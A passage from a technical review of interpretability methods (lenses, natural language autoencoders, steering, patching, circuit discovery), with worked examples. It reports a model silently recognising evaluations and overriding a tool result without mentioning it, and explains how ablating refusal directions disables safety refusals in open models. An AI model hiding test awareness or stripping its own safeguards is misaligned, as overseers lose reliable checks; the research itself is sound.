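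The lens's main weakness is that it detects only concepts with a one-token name. It outputs a loose set of words with no grammar, so "fake" could refer to the scenario, an email or the model's own plan. In the first third of the network the readout is mostly noise, and in the last layers it shows the next word, the same problem Han and colleagues found with probes. It also misses information that the model uses without preparing to state it. When Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right width, no number appeared in the readout, but numbers did appear once the model was asked for the line's length. A mode that runs as automatically as line-breaking could be missing from the readout entirely.

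Nanda's commentary, which Anthropic invited, includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the findings do not depend entirely on Anthropic's own models.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, replaces the list of words with a few paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

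L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The Anthropic NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had instructed to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. This keeps the output readable, but the verbaliser then starts from another model's guesses about what activations contain.

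In the Russian case, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such data and found it.

They also used NLAs before the release of Opus 4.6 to check whether the model was aware of being tested without saying so. In the systematic version, they took 50 random tokens from each response, obtained a description for each, and had a grader flag the response if any description presented the situation as an evaluation. The grader flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. It also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both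 of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

The 5% line is less reliable than it seems. A response is flagged if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even rare mistakes can flag many responses. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of responses. Two out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The grader also counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format". SWE-bench is a programming benchmark, and a model may recognise its format without treating the task as a test.

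Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how test-like the situation seemed. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of evaluation, the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare conditions, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

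The typical error is confabulation. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were right more often when they concerned a text's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

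### Fine differences that verbalisers miss

Recall and derivation can differ in a detail, such as whether the model computed 17 on the way to 34, so descriptions need to capture small differences. The public NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B do this poorly. In one maths problem that asks how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, only the price varies between versions. For all three NLAs, the rebuilt activation was further from the real one than the average activation across versions was. The Gemma descriptions captured some of the difference between prices, while the Qwen descriptions apparently captured none.

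Gemma had to answer 123 easy competition problems without written working. When it was about to answer correctly, the description just before the answer contained the right number in 84% of cases but singled it out from other numbers in only 42%. Before the 78 wrong answers, the description contained the number Gemma was about to give in 47% of cases and never singled it out. Only 16% of the descriptions before correct answers looked at all like a chain of reasoning.

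Even those few descriptions may not reflect a calculation inside the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the problem statements, made up descriptions of Gemma's state, and the best of ten let the reconstructor rebuild the activation as well as the real description did. A verbaliser that can work out the question from the activation could likewise make up a plausible method for solving it. Anthropic's larger NLAs might do better, but for now a description that mentions adding or multiplying is weak evidence that the model derived its answer.

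### Text that excites a direction

Sometimes the researcher already has a direction, from an SAE or a difference in means, and needs to know what it responds to. The usual method is to search a large corpus for passages that excite it, which can find only what the corpus contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model to write such passages. It receives a direction v and generates a text x, and its reward is the best match at any token:

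s(v, x) = highest value over t of cos(v, h(t))

where h(t) is the activation of the original, unchanged model at token t of the generated text. In training, the reward counted only the last 16 tokens. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model, which isn't possible with a description from an NLA.

On 512 SAE features absent from the method's training, the best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and 6.5% of the features never activated in 64 attempts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the method with the other tools on the same model. The first two columns below show how often each tool named a concept that the prompt implied but did not state, minus how often a judge wrongly found an unrelated concept in the same output. The third shows how often a judge picked the concept behind a steering vector from ten candidates, where guessing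 would give 10%.

| Tool | Unstated theme of a passage | Unstated step in a factual prompt | Concept behind a steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | 38.2% | 70.7% | 92.8% |
| Activation inversion | 31.4% | 51.1% | 95.8% |
| J-lens, one layer | 20.6% | 23.9% | 85.3% |
| Corpus search | 8.8% | 12.0% | 61.4% |

The J-lens was at a disadvantage because the judge saw a ten-word summary from it but eight full texts from each of the other tools. Pooling eight layers raised its score in the second column to 45.7%, so a poor choice of layer can lower the score as much as a poor choice of tool. Every tool identified fewer than half of the unstated themes.

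Activation inversion missed 29% of the features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics. This is a bad sign for work on generation modes, which differ more in the structure of the process than in subject. The method also had trouble with exact details. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons that made the model produce a set phrase after a trigger. Given the direction that detected the trigger, the method produced texts that named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a word such as "violin", but in none when it was a three-digit code.

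The generated texts also resemble one another, which makes a direction look narrower than it is. Descriptions that a language model wrote from generated texts matched 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. It would be sensible to use generated text to find what activates the direction most strongly and corpus text to find the full range of text that activates it.

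### Neurons or learned features

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it would be a convenient unit to study if it represented one concept. But many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept across several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them. Results from 2023 supported this view. The median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

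Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites both figures and argues that they reflected weak tools and old architectures. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", because the two can do different things. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated developed from one another, as with a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

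The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

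These results apply mainly to strong activations, and the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is easier than telling apart two passages on the same subject. Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs also applies here, because a small percentage rise in loss can be equivalent to training with much less compute. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters replies to Goodfire that the result depends on the prompts studied. Interpretability is supposed to help with rare and unexpected behaviour, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about such behaviour.

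*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

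In *Part 2* of the same work, Shone and Dunlap found in practical tests that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained vectors.

So the case that neurons are too tangled to study is now much weaker, but learned features may still be useful. For a study of modes, the choice between neurons and learned features depends partly on where the signature arises. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training and avoids reconstruction error. But each neuron belongs to a single MLP, while an SAE on the residual stream also covers what attention heads have written. If attention heads write the signature, or hundreds of neurons each contribute slightly to it, it would be easier to find as a single feature or direction.

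### From a candidate to a hypothesis

A candidate always fits the data that suggested it. Suppose a researcher compares recited with composed passages on all 131,000 features of an SAE like the one De Schamphelaere and colleagues evaluated. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 6,550 features would appear to distinguish the two groups even if none did. A researcher reading descriptions from an NLA makes the same kind of selection, but nobody counts the descriptions they passed over.

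The remedy is to specify the candidate before looking at new data, by writing down the feature or direction, the layer, the tokens to read, the cut-off and the expected result. A J-lens vector, an SAE feature or a neuron is already definite enough, but a text description must first be turned into something measurable. One way is to edit the description, reconstruct the activation from both versions, and subtract the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a description of a planned rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and related words to match. Adding the resulting direction made Opus 4.6 stop rhyming with "rabbit", although it produced a clean new rhyme only part of the time.

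It also helps to check the candidate with a tool that makes different errors. In another of their cases, a calculator tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE features on the model's output. They found that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the tool replied and influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

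For the recited passages, the written prediction might be that a certain feature fires within the first 50 tokens of recitation and rarely in composition. The researcher would test it on, say, 100 recited and 100 composed passages that were not used in the search, matched for style and subject. If the feature fires in 62 of the recited passages and 9 of the composed ones, it passes. If it fires in 62 and 55, it probably responded to something particular to the passages used in the search. When twenty candidates are tested together, each should meet a significance threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025, to limit the risk that one passes by chance.

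## Changing activations to test what they do

A feature that separates recited from composed passages may or may not help the model recite. To find out, researchers change its activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and token, and v a vector of length one along the direction under test. Steering adds a chosen amount α along v, and a negative α pushes the other way:

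h′ = h + αv

Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Activation patching copies in the whole activation from another run, the source, or only the part along v, as in the capitals example:

h′ = h + (h(source) · v − h · v)v

In the two-number example, the unit direction from recall to reasoning is (1, 0). The reasoning prompt at (5, 1) has a dot product of 5 with this direction, so ablation gives (0, 1). Steering with α = 2 gives (7, 1). Patching from the recall prompt at (1, 2) gives (1, 1) if only the component along the direction is copied, and (1, 2) if the whole activation is copied.

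Both recall prompts in that example had a first number of 1, so ablation pushed the activation past recall to a value that no prompt produced. Steering pushed it past 5, the highest reasoning value. Mean ablation is a milder alternative that replaces the part along v with its average over the dataset, which here gives (2.5, 1).

### Sufficiency and necessity

If steering makes a model derive an answer it would otherwise recall, the added vector is sufficient for derivation on those prompts. If ablating a direction stops the model from deriving, that direction is necessary for derivation. Patching can test either, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes the two uses. Denoising copies activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't, to test whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies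 in the other direction, to test whether the replaced part was necessary to maintain it.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose derivation needs two components. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, so only noising finds both. If either component is enough on its own, only denoising finds both, because each can compensate when the other is corrupted. Real models do contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components replaced about 70% of an ablated component's contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of its importance.

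The choice of source prompt determines what a patch tests. If the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre shows where the model represents the landmark, while patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum shows where it represents the language. Locating a mode requires matching the two prompts as carefully as the groups used to train a probe.

### The refusal direction

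*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) is the precedent for testing a direction by both removing and adding it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the instruction and the reply. They then used separate validation prompts to pick one of these vectors for each model. The vector had to prevent refusal when ablated and cause refusal when added, while changing little else.

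Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Ablating the direction at every layer and token sharply reduced the refusals. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

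Later work supports the effect but not the title's implication that only one direction produces it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a search that found several further directions that barely affect one another under ablation. Each disabled refusal far more often than a random vector did.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering Gemma 2 9B along any one of them made it refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones, on a test set where it refused half of each without steering. Because these rates are so close to 100%, the test could hardly have shown a difference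 between the directions' effects.

Ablating any single direction in Gemma eliminated at most 14.1% of its refusals of harmful prompts, whereas ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81.1%. So each direction was sufficient for refusal in general, but none was close to necessary. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, so it is puzzling that doing so removed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the combined test.

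Likewise, a vector computed from arithmetic problems might start derivation on any subject, while ablating it left legal reasoning intact.

### Choices that affect the result

**Layer.** Researchers usually try a range of layers, and they should choose one using data that they won't use for the final test. A failure at one layer means little. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B that a non-linear readout could find at a middle layer but a linear readout could not. Difference-in-means steering fails in such cases, even though the information is present at that layer.

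**Token position.** Changing activations at one token tests what the model does at that point. Changing them at every token has a larger effect, but can also push the final answer directly, which was a problem with Cox and colleagues' steering.

**Strength.** The raw value of α means little across models. Joad and colleagues used 100 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen and 2.5 in Llama. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead states the strength as a fraction of the activation's own length:

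h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The activation (5, 1) has a length of about 5.1, so adding a vector of length 2 gives a relative strength of 2/5.1, or about 0.39. At a relative strength of 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), steering often needs a vector at least as long as the activation. At right angles, a vector that long would turn the activation by 45 degrees or more.

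Testing the effects of both adding and subtracting a vector helps to rule out general damage to the model, which tends to push behaviour the same way in both cases.

A simple count of successes can include broken text. Arditi and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish would have counted as compliance, so they added a second classifier that looked for harmful content. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks two other warning signs, the length of the steered text and how improbable it is under the unsteered model. One method for steering towards compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

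### Naming animals

Leckie, Todd and Foster apply most of these methods to one contrast in their study of category switching. Psychologists have long asked people to name as many animals as they can in a short time. People tend to name several related animals and then jump to another group, much as a foraging animal leaves a patch when food there gets scarce. Leckie and colleagues gave this task to five instruction-tuned models and collected 100 lists from each: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Gemma 2 9B named an average of 36 animals per list, in runs of about three.

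The researchers read the activations at the token just before each animal and at the animal itself. They compressed each activation to 30 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and trained a logistic regression to tell switches from continuations. No animal category appeared in both the training and the test data. In Gemma-2-9B, the best AUROC was 0.72 just before a switch (layer 26) and 0.87 at the switch (layer 16).

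The higher figure is less surprising because the new animal is already in the text by then, and the network can detect that a shark doesn't belong with lions. The 0.72 is for detecting a switch before it appears in the text. Because the probe was tested on held-out categories, it could not simply have learned which animals tend to end a run. It could still have learned uncertainty, since all the models gave the next animal a lower probability before a switch. A classifier that sees only the entropy of the next-token probabilities would show how much of the 0.72 comes from uncertainty.

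Leckie and colleagues also used the J-lens to test whether models switch categories as they run out of animals in the current one (the "patch"). They counted how many of the lens's 25 strongest words were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. The fewer there were, the more likely the model was to switch, with correlations between −0.33 and −0.41 in the middle layers of four models. No lens was available for Llama 3.2 3B.

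Every category has fewer animals left as the list grows, so they compared this count with the number of animals left in the category overall. Gemma-2-9B was the only model in which the lens count from the middle layers predicted switches significantly better. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the lens count did so only in the last fifth of the network, where the lens mostly shows the next word, and in Qwen it never did. The evidence that models track a depleting internal supply, beyond the shrinking category itself, therefore comes mostly from one model.

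The signal along the pre-switch direction also rose over the course of a run in all five models. The researchers fitted the direction to pick out exactly the tokens at the end of a run, which partly explains the high value there but not the earlier rise. An average across lists can rise smoothly even if the signal in each list jumps suddenly at a different point, so the result doesn't show that a model gradually approaches a decision to switch.

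### Steering the switches

In the first intervention, the researchers tried to move a model into a chosen category. They averaged the J-lens vectors of animals in that category, or took the vector of a label such as "water", and added the result in the middle of a run from another category. They scaled the added vector to half the average activation length, or a quarter in Qwen. In Gemma-2-9B, the next animal came from the target category in up to 68% of cases with the animal vectors and 45% with the label vectors.

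The 68% came from layer 40 of 42. Little computation remains after that layer, so adding the vectors for "shark" and "whale" is close to raising the probabilities of those words directly. The 45% came from layer 32 and is better evidence of a category representation, because the model itself had to get from "water" to an animal.

The second intervention used the pre-switch direction, which is not specific to any category. The researchers added or subtracted it at half the average activation length in four models and at a tenth of that average in Qwen, which steering easily disrupted. For comparison, they used a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the pre-switch direction. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B switched at 29% of opportunities. The table shows its switch rates at three layers.

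| Layer | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random vector added | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 26 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 34 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Layer 26 gives the clearest result, since adding or subtracting the direction changed the switching rate greatly while the random vector hardly changed it. At all eight layers tested from 24 to 38, adding the direction raised the rate above 0.29 and subtracting it lowered the rate below 0.29. Between layers 12 and 22, however, both adding and subtracting it increased switching, as damage would. The probe's direction predicts switches about equally well across the layers, so decoding alone did not reveal this difference.

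### Other explanations for the effect

The two interventions need different controls. A random disturbance would rarely make a model name a member of the chosen category, such as a reptile, so success in the first experiment is already fairly specific. But the second experiment counts any jump in the list as a switch, and many kinds of disturbance can cause jumps.

The random vector was probably too lenient a control. Leckie and colleagues built their direction only from the 30 components along which activations vary most. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions lies almost entirely outside those components. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), random directions degraded text less than high-variance directions did, at the same activation length and concept score. A random mixture of the same 30 components would be a fairer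 comparison.

The random condition also seems to have used too few vectors. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, where the normal switch rate was 0.35, adding random vectors gave 0.23 and subtracting them gave 0.64. Random vectors are equally likely to point either way, so an average over many of them should be about the same for both signs. A gap this large suggests that each figure reflects one draw or a handful, and that a single draw can change the switch rate considerably.

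*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that comparing a steering vector only with a random one can fail to reveal that its effect isn't specific. In Qwen, a vector meant to induce a particular word task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. But three structured comparison vectors had larger effects than the intended one, from 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085.

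The sample lists that Leckie and colleagues print for layer 26 suggest repetition as another possible reason for part of the fall to 0.07. The prompt asked for different animals, but the list with the direction subtracted has only 10 different animals among its 21 names. It goes horse, dog, cat, cow, pig, goat, chicken, and then back to cow. A model that keeps repeating the same farm animals will rarely switch. Repetition is a less likely reason for the rise, because the list with the direction added has one repeat in 15 names.

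That second list includes a sloth, an octopus, a pangolin and a platypus. The direction might therefore run from familiar animals to exotic ones, and steering along it could still raise or lower the switch rate. These are single examples, but the full set of lists could show whether this explanation is right. Researchers could recount switches after excluding repeated animals. They could also start steering during a run of sea animals and see whether the model keeps listing sea animals or returns to farm animals.

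Worse damage could go unnoticed, because the scoring leaves out any word that isn't a known animal. The results include no switch rate for one condition, in which the direction was subtracted at layer 2 of Llama 3.2 3B, presumably because too few recognisable animals remained.

Subtracting the direction was meant to keep Llama 3.1 8B in a category, but it never took the switch rate below 0.28, from a normal 0.32. Adding the direction raised the rate to 0.76 at layer 10, but a random vector raised it to 0.61 there, and at four of the five layers tested from 14 to 22 the direction did no better than a random vector. Leckie and colleagues don't know why. One possible explanation is that Llama's switches have varied causes, which no single vector would represent well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works poorly when the activation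 differences between individual pairs of examples point in different directions.

In Gemma-2-9B, the direction influences how often the list changes category, and the effect in the later layers is hard to attribute to random disturbance. It is still unclear whether the model needs the direction to switch categories. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the activation contained, so it is not an ablation. For example, if the direction is the first axis, subtracting 2 along it turns (5, 1) into (3, 1), which still has a large component along the direction.

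### Activations the model never produces

Training adapts a network's later layers to the activations that its earlier layers produce, and how the later layers respond to other activations is partly accidental. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models natural activations as lying near a surface, or manifold, and output quality as falling as steering pushes activations further from it. Researchers can see the problem when the output is garbled, but they may miss it when an unnatural activation produces exactly the answer they predicted through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

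*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change a model's answer even when copying the whole activation does not. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but the later layers ignore it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The source activation is (4, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) ÷ √2 gives (2, 2). The second number is now 2, so the answer changes, and the diagonal appears to carry the difference between the prompts. Copying the whole activation gives (4, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged because the second number is still 0.

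They found such a direction in a real model, in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. Training procedures that reward any effect on the output, such as distributed alignment search, can easily find one. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. Other researchers dispute that the pathway is dormant, because the layer may instead contain two active parts whose effects cancel.

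Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part therefore has more effect than the whole exactly when patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the other diagonal, (1, −1) ÷ √2, gives (2, −2), and its change of −2 in the second number cancels the first diagonal's +2.

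In Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the last state before the output along a learned direction moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement, rather than to have the largest effect, most of the excess disappeared. So researchers who report the effect of a learned direction should also report the effect of replacing the entire state there.

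Difference-in-means vectors involve no such training, but they can also activate unused pathways. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two classes and four inputs. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden unit adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the last two, and activates only if the result is positive. None of the four inputs activates it. The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A solely because of this unit, which no real example of A activates.

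An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if it differs from natural ones only in ways that don't affect what later layers compute. But Grant and colleagues warn that a change with no effect in the contexts tested can alter the output in others.

### Keeping interventions natural

Grant and colleagues propose a penalty for methods that learn their intervention, which grows with the distance between the changed activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a synthetic task, the gap between natural and changed activations was 0.032 after training on behaviour and 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The interventions trained on the penalty also transferred better to new classes. They note that a smaller gap makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

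*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model on natural activations, then uses it to move a steered activation back towards the manifold they lie on while trying to preserve the added concept.

A third approach is to project a changed activation onto the natural manifold and check whether the effect remains. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests this check on pretrained models in which the researchers had planted hidden pathways, so they knew which effects were false. Optimised interventions used the planted pathways when these offered an easier route. When a pathway responded to an unusual combination of units that were each within their normal range, projection detected it only some of the time, and on one pairing of model and task it never did.

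A simple precaution is to base the strength of the intervention on the model's own activations. In the animal lists, researchers could measure how far activations lie along the pre-switch direction just before real switches, then patch those values into tokens in the middle of a run. If Gemma-2-9B then switched more often, the effect would not depend on pushing activations beyond their natural range along that direction. The patched value could still combine with the rest of the activation in a way that doesn't occur naturally, so researchers should also patch the whole activation and compare the two effects.

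## Tracing the components behind memorised text

Many components contribute to a direction in the residual stream, so steering along that direction cannot show which attention heads and MLPs produce a mode. To find them, researchers need a behaviour they can check exactly, such as verbatim recitation, where the output either matches a passage of the training text or doesn't.

### Identifying memorised text

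The usual test for memorisation is k-extractability. The researcher gives the model the first k tokens of a training passage and lets it continue, always taking the most probable token. If the next k tokens match the original exactly, the passage counts as memorised. In most studies, k is 32 or 50. Researchers need to know what the model was trained on, so they tend to use Pythia or GPT-Neo, two model families trained on a public collection called the Pile.

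One wrong token is enough to fail this test. A model that got each token right with probability 0.98 would reproduce only 52% of 32-token passages, if its errors were independent. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled from a published list of passages that Pythia had memorised and could not reproduce 10–20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they suspect the cause was small numerical differences in hardware and software.

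Passing the test doesn't prove that the model stored the passage, either. Ken Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete some passages word for word without having seen them verbatim in training. Near copies or a familiar template can be enough. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated their experiment, and the passages that passed included many software licences and stock phrases such as "You've got family at Ancestry."

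### Guessing and recalling

A 2024 classification divided memorised passages into those with more than five copies in the training text, those that follow a repeating pattern, and the rest. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether Pythia's attention heads behave differently for each class. They recorded the attention weights for each 64-token passage as one grid per layer, and trained small image-recognition networks to predict the passage's class from these grids.

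They compared 54 classifications by the F1 score of the worst-predicted class. This score combines the share of flagged passages that belong to the class with the share of the class that the network finds. The 2024 classification scored 64.7%. The best classification scored 89.0% and had only three classes: non-memorised text, guesses and recall. A guess is a memorised passage in which the first 32 tokens largely determine at least about half of the next 32, and recall covers all other memorised passages. Three classes are easier to predict than four, but after a correction for chance, the best three-class classification still scored 83.6%, compared with 63.7% for the best four-class one.

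In the largest model, the image networks relied most on layer 6 to recognise guesses, where attention formed the diagonal stripes typical of repeated text. To recognise recall, they relied on the last few layers, where tokens attended to the few tokens just before them. Dentan and colleagues inferred these locations from the image networks' gradients and did not ablate anything in Pythia. They also defined guesses partly by the overlap between the two halves of the passage, and repeated text tends to produce diagonal stripes whether or not the model has memorised it. The image networks may therefore have recognised a type of text more than how the model produced it. A classifier trained only on the tokens would test this.

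The same study found no distinct attention pattern for rare memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues found that, during training, updates from other text kept weakening the memory of frequent passages, which therefore needed repetition to survive. Those updates hardly affected memorised passages with few copies. Both findings can be true, since the number of copies could affect how a memory survives training without changing how the model retrieves it.

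### How circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output through the residual stream. GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters has about 32,500 edges. The aim is to find a small set of edges that accounts for a behaviour.

1. The researcher writes pairs of inputs that resemble each other but lead to different behaviour. By convention, one is called clean and the other corrupted.
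2. The researcher scores every edge. Patching edges one at a time would take tens of thousands of runs, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

   score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L ÷ ∂z(v)

   Here z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of component u on the clean and corrupted inputs. The last term is the gradient, which measures how quickly the chosen result L changes with the input to component v.
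3. The researcher ranks the edges, keeps the top n and gives all the others their values from the corrupted run. A search finds the smallest n that preserves enough of the behaviour.
4. The researcher reports the circuit's size and its faithfulness:

   faithfulness = (m − b′) ÷ (b − b′)

   where m is the circuit's result, b the whole model's result on the clean input, and b′ its result on the corrupted input. If b is 4, b′ is −1 and the circuit reaches 3.5, faithfulness is 4.5/5, or 0.9.

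A gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate of a component's effect. Suppose a component's output is 0 on the corrupted input and 2 on the clean one, and L is the amount by which the output exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Corrupting the component lowers L by 1, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so EAP would estimate no effect. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. At 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6, so the estimated drop is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

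A circuit can have high faithfulness and still combine several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. On Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit from the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit was largely the two separate circuits combined. A set of memorised passages could produce the same kind of mixture if the model recalls some and guesses others. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by their edge scores before looking for circuits.

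### Two circuits for recitation

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) applied EAP-IG to GPT-Neo 125M. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages in the Pile, they kept the 4,047 for which the model reproduced the second 50 tokens perfectly. They then shortened each opening until the continuation no longer resembled the original. At this point the model's top prediction is a token that leads away from the memorised text, but supplying the right token would make the model resume it.

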